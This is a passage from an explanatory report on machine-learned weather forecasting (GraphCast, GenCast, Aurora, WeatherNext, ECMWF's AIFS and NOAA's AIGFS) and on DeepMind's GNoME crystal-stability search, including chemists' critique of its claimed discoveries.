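over grid points i, forecast steps and starting times, where j runs over the 227 quantities. The factor aᵢ allows for the area around each grid point, and sⱼ puts quantities with different units on the same scale. The weight wⱼ is larger for air at higher pressure, so the dense air near the ground counts for most. For the first 300,000 rounds of adjustment, the network predicted a single six-hour step. In the last 11,000, it predicted chains that lengthened from two steps to 12, or three days.

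Fitting those chains into memory was an engineering problem. One 12-step example barely fitted into a TPU's 32 GB, even after the team stored numbers at lower precision and recalculated intermediate results instead of keeping them. The team described GraphCast as the largest version it could practically fit, though it is far smaller than a language model.

### How GraphCast compared with HRES

Lam and colleagues made 1,380 comparisons, covering 69 of the quantities at 20 lead times up to ten days. GraphCast had the lower error in 90.3% of them. Most of the comparisons it lost were in the stratosphere, where the weights wⱼ were so small that errors barely affected training. With the top two levels excluded, GraphCast was significantly better in 99.7% of the comparisons. It also beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of the 252 targets they shared.

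Lam and colleagues took more care over the starting conditions than Huawei's team did. ERA5 includes observations from up to nine hours after some of its time points and up to three hours after others. They used only the time points with the three-hour limit, because HRES's starting states also include observations from up to three hours ahead. They scored GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational estimates, so that neither was penalized for small differences between the two records.

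GraphCast predicts rain, but Lam and colleagues left rain out of the scores because ERA5's rainfall data has known errors. HRES gives far more detail than GraphCast, with a finer grid, 137 levels and hourly results for the first few days. GraphCast did well on some dangerous weather without being trained specifically for it. It placed cyclones more accurately than HRES from 18 hours to nearly five days ahead, and its error for atmospheric rivers, the narrow bands of moist air that bring much of California's rain, was 10 to 25% lower. It predicted extreme heat better at five and ten days ahead, but HRES was better at 12 hours.

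### Smoothed forecasts and GenCast

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both blur their forecasts when the weather is uncertain, a fault that comes from how their developers trained them. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second is equally likely to hit town A or town B, and the other town will be calm. A forecast that puts the storm in one town has no error half the time and a total squared error of 40² + 40² = 3,200 the other half, an average of 1,600. A forecast of 20 metres per second in both towns always has a total squared error of 20² + 20² = 800. The second forecast has half the average error, even though it can never come true. A network trained to reduce squared error therefore learns to blur uncertain weather, and the blurring increases further ahead as uncertainty grows.

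HRES uses physical equations, which produce sharp storms, and it is penalized heavily when it puts them in the wrong place. A blurrier forecast is penalized less, so critics could reasonably ask whether GraphCast had beaten HRES just by blurring. Lam and colleagues tested this by blurring each model's forecasts by the amount that most reduced their errors. GraphCast still won 88.0% of the comparisons, so blurring explains little of its advantage on the score. Its blurred forecasts could still be a poor guide for someone deciding whether to evacuate a particular town.

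An ensemble can represent both outcomes in the example of the two towns, because some of its forecasts send the storm to A and others to B. Its average is also smooth, which makes it harder to beat than HRES on squared error. Kochkov and colleagues chose ENS as the baseline for NeuralGCM because it was the most accurate physical system for most forecast lengths. Huawei had tried to build an ensemble by adding small random changes to Pangu-Weather's starting state. The average of 100 such forecasts was better than a single one at five to seven days, but the forecasts stayed too close together, so they understated the uncertainty.

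DeepMind's GenCast generates one plausible future at a time instead of an average of them all. It is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It starts with random noise and removes it in stages, guided by the two most recent weather states, until a realistic state for 12 hours later remains. That state then helps produce the next one. Repeating the process with different noise produces different forecasts, which together form an ensemble.

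*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) reported that its model could produce a 15-day ensemble in eight minutes and was more skilful than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. It was also better at predicting extreme weather, cyclone tracks and wind power. GenCast's forecasts too had started from ERA5 and were scored against it, but Google later built a version for daily use. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compares Google's next design, the Functional Generative Network, with that version's public forecasts. Although developers train this network to give the right range of outcomes at each place separately, it produces weather maps that make sense as a whole.

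### Aurora's two stages of training

Huawei and DeepMind had each trained their first models on one dataset for one job. For Aurora, Microsoft's team instead followed the foundation-model approach used for language models. *MAUSAM* (2025), an outside assessment of AI forecasts during the South Asian monsoon, lists Aurora's training data as ERA5, past forecasts from ECMWF and the US weather service, a NASA reanalysis, climate simulations, and air-quality data from the European Union's Copernicus programme. Physics-based models helped produce all of these datasets, so Aurora depends even more on conventional forecasting than GraphCast does.

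The datasets are hard to combine because they don't all contain the same variables. Aurora handles this by giving the network learned labels for each variable, for position and time, and for how far ahead it should predict. The labelled data go into a three-dimensional Swin transformer from the same family as Pangu-Weather's network. Both networks shrink the map in stages and then expand it again.

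During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next state of the atmosphere from this mixture. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing to train the same parameters on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Wind carries pollution and raises waves, so a network that already predicts wind well has less to learn about either. Bodnar and colleagues reported that the fine-tuned versions beat the operational forecasts for air quality, ocean waves, cyclone tracks and high-resolution weather while using a small fraction of the computation. *Xaurora* (2026), a later paper that builds on the model, describes it more cautiously as competitive with the best physical and learned systems.

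The first Aurora gave a single forecast with no measure of uncertainty, and its weather version didn't predict rain. Microsoft addressed both gaps in Aurora 1.5, released as open source in July 2026. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、気象予測AI「Aurora 1.5」をオープンソースで公開* (2026), the new version adds 22 variables, including rainfall, and produces hourly forecasts and ensembles. In Microsoft's own analysis, Aurora 1.5's ensembles were better than ECMWF's on 88.9% of targets. The company still recommends the model as a complement to physical models and warns that its output may contain hallucinations, or convincing but false results.

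Aurora's list of contributions shows how a company divides this kind of work. Four people designed, built and tested almost all of the model, and a fifth ran the cyclone experiments. Two others handled the engineering infrastructure, a job that AlQuraishi had found almost nobody doing in university protein laboratories. Another helped keep the project on schedule. Jonathan Weyn, who had built some of the first neural networks for global weather forecasting at the University of Washington and was by then at Microsoft, helped with the comparisons against weather stations. His colleagues Johannes Brandstetter and Jayesh Gupta, who contributed to the original idea, had co-written the paper on ClimaX, an earlier foundation model for weather and climate. So Microsoft had specialists as well as general AI researchers, and had recruited some of those specialists from the academic groups that started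 the field.

### Stronger storms and fresher observations

Google has since worked on the two problems that Huawei's team had traced to ERA5: the weak cyclones and the unrealistic starting point. It now calls its weather models WeatherNext.

Cyclones were also hard for physical models to forecast. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, published in Nature in August 2026, explains that large-scale winds steer a storm, while its strength depends on fine detail around the core. A physical model needs a very fine grid to capture the core, but running that grid over the whole area that determines the path takes too much computing power. Forecasters have therefore relied on different models for path and strength.

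WeatherNext Cyclones predicts both, on a grid with points 28 km apart. According to ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026), Google trained it on global atmospheric data and historical records of nearly 5,000 storms. Those records include each storm's real strength, which ERA5 lacks, so the model had better training data than Pangu-Weather. Its three-day forecasts are about as accurate as older models' two-day forecasts. Researchers only partly understand how it achieves this accuracy on such a coarse grid.

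The model had already helped forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center in 2025 to predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica. This forecast is better evidence than a test on past weather, because nobody knew the outcome and the model had to start from the data available at the time. But one storm can't establish how reliable the model is. Google developed the system with the Hurricane Center's forecasters, the UK Met Office and other agencies, and has published the code and trained parameters.

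WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, starts its forecasts from newer data. Earlier models began with an analysis, a public centre's estimate of the current weather, which was hours old by the time it arrived. Any errors in it passed into the forecast. The abstract of *WeatherNext 3* says the model also uses the latest weather satellite images, which lets it begin a new forecast every hour. Its developers trained it partly on weather station measurements and satellite rainfall estimates, so it no longer learns rainfall from ERA5's faulty record. At stations not used in its training, it predicted temperature and humidity more accurately than other global models.

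This reduces the dependence on physical models but does not end it, because the satellite images supplement the analysis and much of the training data still comes from reanalysis. NVIDIA's new assimilation model is a more direct attempt to remove that dependence.

### What came from AI and what from meteorology

Most of the methods in these models came from general AI research. Pangu-Weather and Aurora use windowed attention, which came from image recognition. GenCast uses diffusion, which came from image generation, and Aurora's pretraining followed by fine-tuning came from language models. GraphCast's message passing is closer to scientific computing, but DeepMind developed it for physical systems in general. Most of these methods were public before anyone applied them to global weather.

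Meteorologists supplied the data and decided much of what the networks should predict and how to judge them. Huawei took its 13 pressure levels from WeatherBench. DeepMind modelled its scorecard on the one ECMWF uses to check upgrades to its own system, and based its method for finding cyclones on ECMWF's published procedure. Adjustments for latitude, air pressure and the shape of the Earth turned the general designs into weather models. *ArchesWeatherGen* suggests that such adjustments help a network make better use of its training and also make forecasters more willing to trust it.

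In 2026 the three companies' models have quite different uses. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announces that Google uses the model in Search, Maps and the Gemini chatbot, and sells it through its cloud service. Engadget's *Google's new AI weather model uses live satellite data for higher-resolution forecasts* adds that the company is promoting it to wind and solar energy producers, with forecasts of wind at turbine height. Google's weather research once served mainly to demonstrate what AI could do, but it has become a product, which gives Google a reason to keep improving it.

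Microsoft has invited public-interest organisations to test Aurora 1.5 on their own systems, and outsiders are already adapting the earlier version. *Xaurora* starts from Microsoft's trained parameters and makes small changes to Aurora so that it generates ensembles. Pangu-Weather's influence is clearest in other researchers' work, where it remains a standard example of how to adapt a vision network to the atmosphere.

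## Weather models built by the public forecasting centres

After Huawei and DeepMind claimed to have beaten ECMWF's forecasts, ECMWF ran the companies' models itself and then built its own. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) went into operation in February 2025, with round-the-clock support for the weather services that use it. The US weather agency, NOAA, followed ten months later.

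### ECMWF's trial of Pangu-Weather

Huawei had started its test forecasts from ERA5, but a working forecaster has to start from the operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that ECMWF makes several times a day. In *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*, Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023), who all worked at ECMWF, tested Pangu-Weather against the centre's own competing physics-based model, the IFS. They installed Pangu-Weather on ECMWF's computers and started both models from the same operational analysis. They then scored both against later analyses and against temperature readings from European weather stations.

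In forecasts more than three days ahead, Pangu-Weather's errors for the main upper-air measures were about as small as those of the IFS. For roughly the first four days, it did better when started from the operational analysis than from ERA5, the data it was trained on. The team found that blurring could explain little of these scores, because the forecasts, though lacking fine detail, matched the IFS in overall variability. The model's faults included errors that grew quickly over the central Arctic and cyclones that were too weak.

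ECMWF put Pangu-Weather's forecasts on its public website in July 2023, as Zhang reported in *Why a European weather agency is using China’s artificial intelligence model*. By early 2026 it was running Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora and FourCastNet twice a day. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, write that these models "inspired the creation of the AIFS".

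### How AIFS works

The first version of AIFS began running in October 2023, ten months after the GraphCast paper. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS*, say that they took their inspiration from Keisler's model and GraphCast. It had the same three stages as both, and its grid points were about one degree apart. In February 2024, ECMWF moved to ERA5's full resolution and replaced the middle of the network with a transformer:

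1. The input is the weather now and six hours ago, on the grid that ERA5 itself uses. This grid has fewer points towards the poles, so it needs only 542,080, where an ordinary latitude-longitude grid of similar spacing needs 1,038,240.
2. An encoder gathers the data onto 40,320 internal points about one degree apart.
3. The information passes through 16 transformer layers. In each, a point exchanges information only with points in a window of nearby latitudes.
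4. A decoder returns the result to the full grid as a prediction for six hours later.

ECMWF first trained AIFS on GraphCast's schedule, then fine-tuned it on its own operational analyses from 2019 and 2020, the kind of data AIFS would start from in daily use. The whole process took about a week on 64 NVIDIA A100s, or roughly 450 GPU-days, somewhat less than Aurora's initial training on the same kind of chip.

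Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, trained a revised version in about three days on Leonardo, a publicly funded supercomputer in Italy. They also fixed errors in its rainfall forecasts. The earlier version sometimes predicted negative rainfall, as GraphCast can, and it produced far too much drizzle. The new version passes its raw rainfall output x through the function max(0, x), which turns negative values into zero. This also makes dry weather easier to learn, because the network can output any negative number instead of having to hit exactly zero. Convective rain, the kind that falls from thunderstorms, sometimes exceeded total rain in the old version, so a similar function now limits it to a fraction of the total between 0 and 1.

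The 2024 paper has 16 authors, about as many as the GraphCast paper. They include Peter Dueben, who had trained ECMWF's small network in 2018, and Florence Rabier, then the centre's director-general. The 2025 paper has 21 authors, all at ECMWF. A public centre could therefore assemble a team as large as DeepMind's. However, it built AIFS with PyTorch, a free software package that originated at Meta.

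The single forecast became operational on 25 February 2025. In the University of Reading's *ECMWF AI forecasts become operational* (2025), the meteorologist Andrew Charlton-Perez called it the first AI-based model to enter operations at a major weather prediction centre.

### An ensemble that doesn't blur

AIFS's single forecasts blur uncertain weather for the same reason GraphCast's do, since ECMWF trained both versions on squared error. For its ensemble, ECMWF switched to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). During training, the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, from the same starting state but with different random noise. The score compares both with what actually happened, y. In its "fair" form, for two forecasts, it is

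½ ( |x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| ) − ½ |x₁ − x₂|

and lower is better. The first part rewards forecasts close to the truth, and the second rewards forecasts that differ from each other. Suppose a town has an even chance of a 40-metre-per-second wind or a calm day. Two forecasts of 20 always score 20. If each forecast independently picks 40 or 0 at random, the average score is 10. The network therefore does better by predicting weather that could happen than by predicting the average.

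If x₁ equals y exactly, the fair form gives a score of zero whatever x₂ is, so an absurd second forecast goes unpenalised. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), the research paper behind the ensemble, introduces an "almost fair" version that fixes this.

ECMWF's AIFS ENS became operational on 1 July 2025 with an ensemble of 51 forecasts. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson (2025) report upper-air errors up to 25% lower than those of the physics-based ensemble. Each forecast step needs one run of the network, whereas a diffusion model like GenCast needs many. They also say that NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and DeepMind's Functional Generative Network later adopted the same way of training, with a CRPS loss. Google's NeuralGCM had used a CRPS loss earlier, so the idea wasn't ECMWF's alone, but by 2025 the forecasting centres and the AI laboratories were adopting each other's methods.

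The physical ensemble still predicted wind near the ground better than AIFS when Lang and Magnusson checked both against weather stations. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain on the southern Alps in a day. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the rain. AIFS underestimated it by more, probably because its grid points are 30 km apart, compared with 9 km for the physical ensemble.

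### AIFS against the other models

AIFS is moderately more accurate than the IFS, which is a physical model, and about as accurate as the best company models of its generation. Lang and colleagues found that its errors were roughly 10% lower than the IFS's through most of the lower atmosphere. AIFS and GraphCast were much closer, and each was more accurate for weeks at a time.

ECMWF's annual verification supports this. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) rate AIFS and GraphCast as very similar in the upper air. They estimate that the learned models lead the IFS by about a third of a forecast day, similar to the IFS's lead over other centres' physical models, though the IFS had by then slightly overtaken Pangu-Weather. AIFS and Aurora were better than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather at forecasting temperature near the ground five days ahead, while AIFS and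 GraphCast were equally good for wind. The long-run comparison doesn't include FourCastNet, and ECMWF now regards the version it ran as superseded by NVIDIA's later work.

ECMWF is evaluating its own model here, and most of the upper-air scores use its own analyses as the truth. Its reports do include unflattering results. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that AIFS has 10 to 15% more skill than the IFS but does worse in mountainous areas. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reproduces the assessment of the committee that advises ECMWF on behalf of its member states. The committee called AIFS a world-leading achievement, but also noted that its skill was similar to that of several other learned models and had declined slightly over the past year.

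### The May 2026 upgrade

On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the IFS and AIFS together. ECMWF (2026) announced that AIFS version 2 would add snow cover and 11 ocean-wave variables. The new version's wave-height errors are about 10% lower than the physical model's, which *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) equates to roughly a day's extra warning. ECMWF was again second, as Aurora had already forecast waves in 2024.

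The upgrade also exposed a weakness in learned models, which start from the IFS analysis and can get worse when it changes. Before the switch, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues ran the models on two months of the new analyses. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet were hardly affected, but GraphCast, Aurora and the old AIFS got worse because their developers had fine-tuned them on the old analyses. GraphCast's forecasts became too cold over north-eastern Europe and Russia. According to *Implementation of AIFS v2* by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, some of the old AIFS's temperature errors rose by up to 20%.

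ECMWF could repair its own model before switching to the new system by training it on prototype data from that system. Outsiders who fine-tune on ECMWF's analyses have to adapt to each upgrade. This gives the institute that produces the starting data an advantage in keeping forecasts accurate year after year, even if a company's model is more accurate in the first comparison.

ECMWF stopped running the four company models at the same time. Besides the damage from the upgrade, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues pointed out that the versions of Aurora and Pangu-Weather they ran didn't predict rain. They also said that users could now use learned models from the German, Canadian and US weather services.

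### Shared software and 17 national services

ECMWF built AIFS with Anemoi, an open-source toolkit that it now develops with national weather services. Anemoi prepares training data in a form that GPUs can read quickly, trains and monitors models, and runs the trained models to produce forecasts. ECMWF lists five European supercomputers on which Anemoi can train models. Germany's weather service used Anemoi for its own operational model, AICON.

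Since 2024, ECMWF and 17 national services have also run a joint machine-learning project, led by the Norwegian and Swiss services. Members divide the work, share trained models and use ECMWF's GPUs, without a central laboratory. In one study, Belgian and Dutch researchers compared two kinds of model for detailed regional forecasts and found them about equally accurate. One covers only the region and takes the weather at its borders from another forecast, while the other covers the globe on a grid that becomes finer over the region. Norway's service took its regional model, Bris, from single forecasts to ensembles within two years.

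This is close to the opposite of the secrecy that AlQuraishi criticised among academic protein groups. But it means bringing 17 organisations up to the same standard, which a single company team doesn't have to do. ECMWF reports that some services already have reliable systems for training and running models, while others still prepare data and check models partly by hand.

### Forecasts directly from observations

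All the operational models described so far need a physics-based analysis to start from. ECMWF's AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction) does not. It is a version of AIFS that ECMWF trained only on observations, with no reanalysis. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the model processes the latest 30 hours of measurements in five successive six-hour windows to estimate the state of the atmosphere, then forecasts from that estimate.

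In November 2026, ECMWF announced a prototype that runs daily on live data. It can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations, and hourly updates look feasible. It uses only some of the available instruments. It also has to handle missing and faulty readings, a problem researchers can fix in advance when they test on past weather. ECMWF's long experience helps with this, because the prototype takes its data from the same system that collects and checks observations for the IFS.

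Aardvark, a model developed mainly at the University of Cambridge, had shown the approach could work. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (2025), by Anna Allen, Stratis Markou and colleagues, describes how the model turns observations into both global forecasts and local ones for individual weather stations. On a coarse grid of 1.5 degrees, Aardvark beat the US Global Forecast System on many measures while using a small fraction of the observations. Schultz and colleagues had thought this full chain, from observations to forecasts, would need several breakthroughs.

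Aardvark relied partly on physical models, through its use of ERA5 in training. Its team included a researcher from ECMWF, and Wessel Bruinsma and Richard Turner also worked on Microsoft's Aurora, so it was not a purely academic project. But it shows that a university could lead work on a harder problem than FourCastNet had addressed, at about the same time as public centres and companies.

ECMWF has also extended AIFS to forecasts of up to six weeks with AIFS-SUBS, which it began running experimentally in late 2026. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes a network that moves forward a day at a time, so a six-week forecast takes 42 steps instead of 168. Its skill matches that of ECMWF's physical ensemble from the second week to the sixth. It can also predict part of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that circles the globe over several weeks, about eight days further ahead.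 Much of the skill at this range comes from events that happen only a few times a year, so ECMWF kept the five years from 2007 to 2011 out of the training data and used them for testing.

### NOAA's adaptation of GraphCast

NOAA launched its Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) in December 2025. The agency said its developers had started with GraphCast and fine-tuned it on NOAA's own analyses. A companion system, AIGEFS, produces an ensemble of forecasts, and a hybrid system combines that ensemble with NOAA's physics-based one.

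Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that a 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that the physical model needs. NOAA expects its new systems to use 91% to 99% less computing. Daryl Kleist, deputy director of the NOAA centre that built them, cautioned that these figures exclude training. DeepMind had already paid for GraphCast's original training, so NOAA avoided much of that cost too. Kleist also attributed much of the models' skill to the analyses used in training, which came mainly from older physical models.

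### How long the public centres took

The table counts the months from a company's first paper to a public centre's operational model of the same general kind.

| Company model | First paper | Public model | Operational | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | February 2022 | AIFS, single forecast | February 2025 | 36 |
| Pangu-Weather | November 2022 | AIFS, single forecast | February 2025 | 27 |
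| GraphCast | December 2022 | AIFS, single forecast | February 2025 | 26 |
| GraphCast | December 2022 | AIGFS | December 2025 | 36 |
| GenCast | December 2023 | AIFS, ensemble | July 2025 | 19 |

The delays in the table include the time a weather service needs to show that a model runs reliably every day, whereas a protein model counts as finished when its developers release it. ECMWF had a working AIFS ten months after GraphCast and a full-resolution version after 14, then spent another year testing and improving the model with its member states. The time it took to build a comparable model was therefore much closer than the table's figures to the seven or eight months that university groups took to match the first two versions of AlphaFold.

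### Why the centres were late

ECMWF had little reason to gamble on replacing its physical model, which improved a little every year and which dozens of countries relied on. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues' 2023 paper calls this steady progress by its usual name, the "quiet revolution". The centre also believed that a competitive neural network would need a very large training effort. A company, by contrast, loses little if its weather model fails. ECMWF already had the data, since it had made ERA5, and its own staff had tried neural networks in 2018. Lack of compute is a weak explanation for its caution, because its later training runs were modest and NVIDIA had used public supercomputers in its own weather work.

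Peter Bauer and Peter Dueben, who had written ECMWF's 2018 paper, watched companies overtake a line of research they had helped to start. In *Deep learning and a changing economy in weather and climate prediction* (2023), they and their colleagues described growing private interest in a traditionally public enterprise and called for a public-private partnership to combine physics-based and data-driven methods. This largely happened, with ECMWF supplying the data and independent tests, companies supplying designs and proof that they worked, and NOAA building directly on a company's model.

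The centres had most of what they needed to lead without waiting for the companies' results, as Keisler's one-person model had suggested in February 2022. He presented it at an ECMWF workshop, yet AIFS appeared only after the Pangu-Weather and GraphCast papers had claimed outright victories over ECMWF's conventional model and ECMWF had confirmed for itself that Pangu-Weather held up in realistic conditions. Without the companies, researchers at ECMWF or a university would most likely have built a competitive model anyway, perhaps a few years later, starting from Keisler's design. The companies probably did more to speed up the centres' decision to invest than to expand what the centres could do.

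## GNoME: materials discovery at DeepMind

GNoME, short for graph networks for materials exploration, predicts whether an inorganic crystal would be stable. DeepMind published it in November 2023 and announced 2.2 million new crystals. Five months later, two experienced materials chemists reported that they had yet to find a strikingly new one among the entries they checked.

### What makes a crystal stable

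A crystal that holds together is still unstable if its atoms would have less energy rearranged into other compounds, because it tends to break down into them. To judge a proposed crystal's stability, researchers therefore compare its energy with that of every mixture of known substances that contains the same atoms in the same proportions.

Take two imaginary elements, A and B, and set the energy of each pure element to zero. Suppose chemists know one compound, AB, with an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and someone proposes A₃B. Four atoms of A₃B could instead form one A and one B joined as AB, plus two atoms of pure A. The average energy of that mixture is

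½ × (−1.00) + ½ × 0 = −0.50 eV per atom

If A₃B has an energy of −0.40, it is unstable because it can lower its energy by splitting up. If its energy is −0.60, it is stable because no known mixture has a lower energy.

On a graph of energy against the share of B, a string pulled tight underneath all the points would touch only the stable substances. Researchers call this boundary the convex hull, and a crystal's height above or below the hull is its decomposition energy.

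Each discovery can lower the hull. Suppose A₂B has an energy of −0.70. The best mixture of A and AB has an energy of −0.67, so A₂B looks stable if those are the only alternatives. But once A₃B is discovered at −0.60, a mixture of A₃B and AB reaches −0.73, and A₂B is no longer stable. Both crystals lie below the old hull, but only A₃B is on the new one, which is why DeepMind's two headline totals differ.

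The energies come from density functional theory (DFT), which calculates them from the overall density of the electrons instead of tracking how each electron affects all the others. Still, the computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of the repeating unit makes a calculation take about eight times as long. A computer also has to repeat the calculation many times for each candidate, shifting the atoms until the forces on them vanish, a process called relaxation.

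### What GNoME took from public science

The Materials Project, based at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had been running such calculations for more than a decade. It takes known crystals from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of about 200,000 experimental entries, and adds computed properties. It also lists predicted crystals that nobody has made.

Merchant and colleagues trained their first network on the project's 2018 data, started from its March 2021 catalogue, and used its open-source software. They also copied most of its DFT settings so that old and new energies would be comparable. More starting crystals came from a second public database, the Open Quantum Materials Database. By their recalculation, public efforts had found about 48,000 stable crystals by 2023.

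Academics had tried machine learning on the problem too. In *Predicting energy and stability of known and hypothetical crystals* (2021), Pandey, Qu and colleagues at two universities and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory trained a graph network on about 27,500 DFT calculations. They found that a network needs examples of both stable and high-energy structures to rank candidates correctly. GNoME's loop produces many high-energy examples because DFT also returns the energies of candidates that prove unstable.

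DeepMind's team combined machine learning with considerable knowledge of materials science, as several of GNoME's six authors had done related work. Muratahan Aykol had co-written a 2013 paper on the Open Quantum Materials Database. Simon Batzner was first author of the NequIP paper, which described a network that DeepMind later trained on GNoME's data. Gowoon Cheon had helped devise the method the team used to count layered materials.

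### How GNoME searches

The system repeats four steps:

1. Generate candidates. One program swaps elements in known crystals, including swaps that replace only some of the atoms of an element. It produced more than a billion candidates over the project. Another program starts from chemical formulas alone, with looser rules about how elements combine.
2. Predict energies. A graph neural network, the same general design as GraphCast's, has atoms as its nodes and links those less than 4 Å apart. After three to six rounds of message passing, it outputs the crystal's total energy. Ten such networks vote, and the system uses the median.
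3. Check by DFT. The best candidates go through relaxation. For a promising formula with no known structure, the program tries 100 random arrangements of the atoms.
4. Retrain. The new energies become training data, and the newly found stable crystals become starting points for more swaps.

DeepMind ran six rounds of this process, which is called active learning. The partial swaps in the first step mattered a great deal because ordinary substitution replaces every atom of an element. It therefore can't turn a simple perovskite, a common crystal type, into a double perovskite, in which two metals occupy the sites that one metal fills in the simple form. Merchant and colleagues traced 232,477 of their final crystals to partial swaps.

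The hit rate is the share of candidates that DFT confirms as stable relative to the Materials Project. By the last round, it had risen from below 6% to above 80% for known structures, and from below 3% to above 33% for formulas alone. An earlier search had a hit rate of about 1%. The network's average error fell from 21 to 11 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, and kept falling predictably as the data grew. The final networks also made useful predictions for crystals with five or more elements, although their training data had none.

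### What DeepMind counted

The search found 2.2 million structures below the old hull. When these were compared with one another, 381,000 remained on the new hull, bringing the total of known stable crystals to 421,000. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) described the smaller group as "380,000 stable materials that could power future technologies".

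In January 2023 the team searched the ICSD and found that experimenters elsewhere had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, which confirms those predictions. But only 184 were new since the project began, so most of the matches show that GNoME could recover crystals somebody had already made. The 736 are about 0.2% of the stable list. Almost nobody had tried to make the others, so the lack of matches isn't evidence against them, but it leaves most of the list untested.

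Merchant and colleagues ran a second check with a more accurate version of DFT. About 84% of the two- and three-element crystals still had negative phase-separation energies, compared with about 90% of those in the Materials Project. This shows that the network hadn't simply learned the quirks of one approximation.

### Where the compute went

Most of GNoME's computing probably went into physics calculations rather than training neural networks. Merchant and colleagues refer to hundreds of millions of first-principles calculations, whereas they trained the NequIP model on four of Google's third-generation TPUs. Although a university could have obtained four such chips, few could have run that many density functional theory calculations.

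The network reduced the number of calculations wasted on unstable candidates. Finding 2.2 million stable structures would require relaxing about 220 million candidates at a hit rate of 1%, but fewer than 3 million at 80%. The hit rate rose gradually, so the true number lies somewhere between, but the network still avoided a large number of calculations.

The atomic magnets in a magnetic crystal can be arranged in several ways, with different energies. The team tried only the simplest arrangement because testing more at this scale would have taken too much computation, even for Google.

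The calculations also provided training data for interatomic potentials, networks that predict how atoms move, because each relaxation records the forces on the atoms at every step. Earlier potentials usually had to be trained separately for each material. DeepMind trained NequIP on GNoME's relaxations, and the resulting potential could predict which of 623 compounds outside its training data would conduct ions well, a property that matters for solid batteries.

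### Cheetham and Seshadri's objections

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, both of the University of California, Santa Barbara, have spent decades making new compounds. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), they asked whether GNoME's crystals were credible, novel and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three.

Their main complaint concerns disorder. GNoME's list includes TbSmSeO₂, with terbium and samarium in separate positions. The two ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random over the same positions. The result would be a variant of the known compound La₂SeO₂.

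DFT gets this wrong because it calculates energy at absolute zero, in a small repeating unit where every atom needs a definite place. Heat favours disorder. At temperature T, nature minimises not the energy E but the free energy

F = E − TS

where S, the entropy, is higher for a random mixture. For two elements mixed half and half, the entropy is k ln 2 per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 kelvin this lowers the free energy by about 60 meV per position, or 24 meV per atom in TbSmSeO₂. That is roughly twice the network's average error, so a more accurate network wouldn't solve the problem.

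Cheetham and Seshadri thought this affected much of the list. Ordering the atoms artificially makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types among GNoME's 384,870 published entries, which make up about a third of the list, all lack a centre of symmetry. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for 1% of structures.

They also drew ten entries at random and found a known counterpart for every one, usually with higher symmetry. Ten is a small sample, but if only half the list had such counterparts, a random sample of ten would include only entries with counterparts about once in a thousand tries. Artificial ordering may explain many of the 45,500 new structural types that Merchant and colleagues reported, since an ordered version of a known crystal counts as a new type.

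Cheetham and Seshadri also questioned whether the compounds were useful. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute amounts, and another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list. They argued that a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful, so DeepMind's list was of proposed compounds rather than materials. They also doubted the suggested battery materials, because the elements that let lithium move easily through a crystal tend to make the crystal break down in a working battery.

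The critique is milder than its summary suggests. The two chemists found the overall chemical compositions believable and the underlying approach sound. They wanted DeepMind to add basic chemical knowledge, such as the near-identical behaviour of the rare earths, and to filter out variants of known crystals before claiming "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

DeepMind had already conceded some of this in its paper. The conclusion lists entropy and whether the crystals can be made among the open problems, and notes that later discoveries could push entries off the hull. The headline claim didn't change, however, and six months after the critique Aykol (2024) still presented more than 400,000 new stable inorganic materials in his slides. The criticism about disorder remains the hardest to answer, because DeepMind's second round of DFT also assumed ordered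 crystals.

### The separate dispute over the A-Lab

This argument is about DeepMind's claim to have predicted crystals. People often confuse it with one about the claim by the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, to have made crystals. The GNoME and A-Lab papers appeared in *Nature* on the same day and shared two authors, and Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI* covered them as one story.

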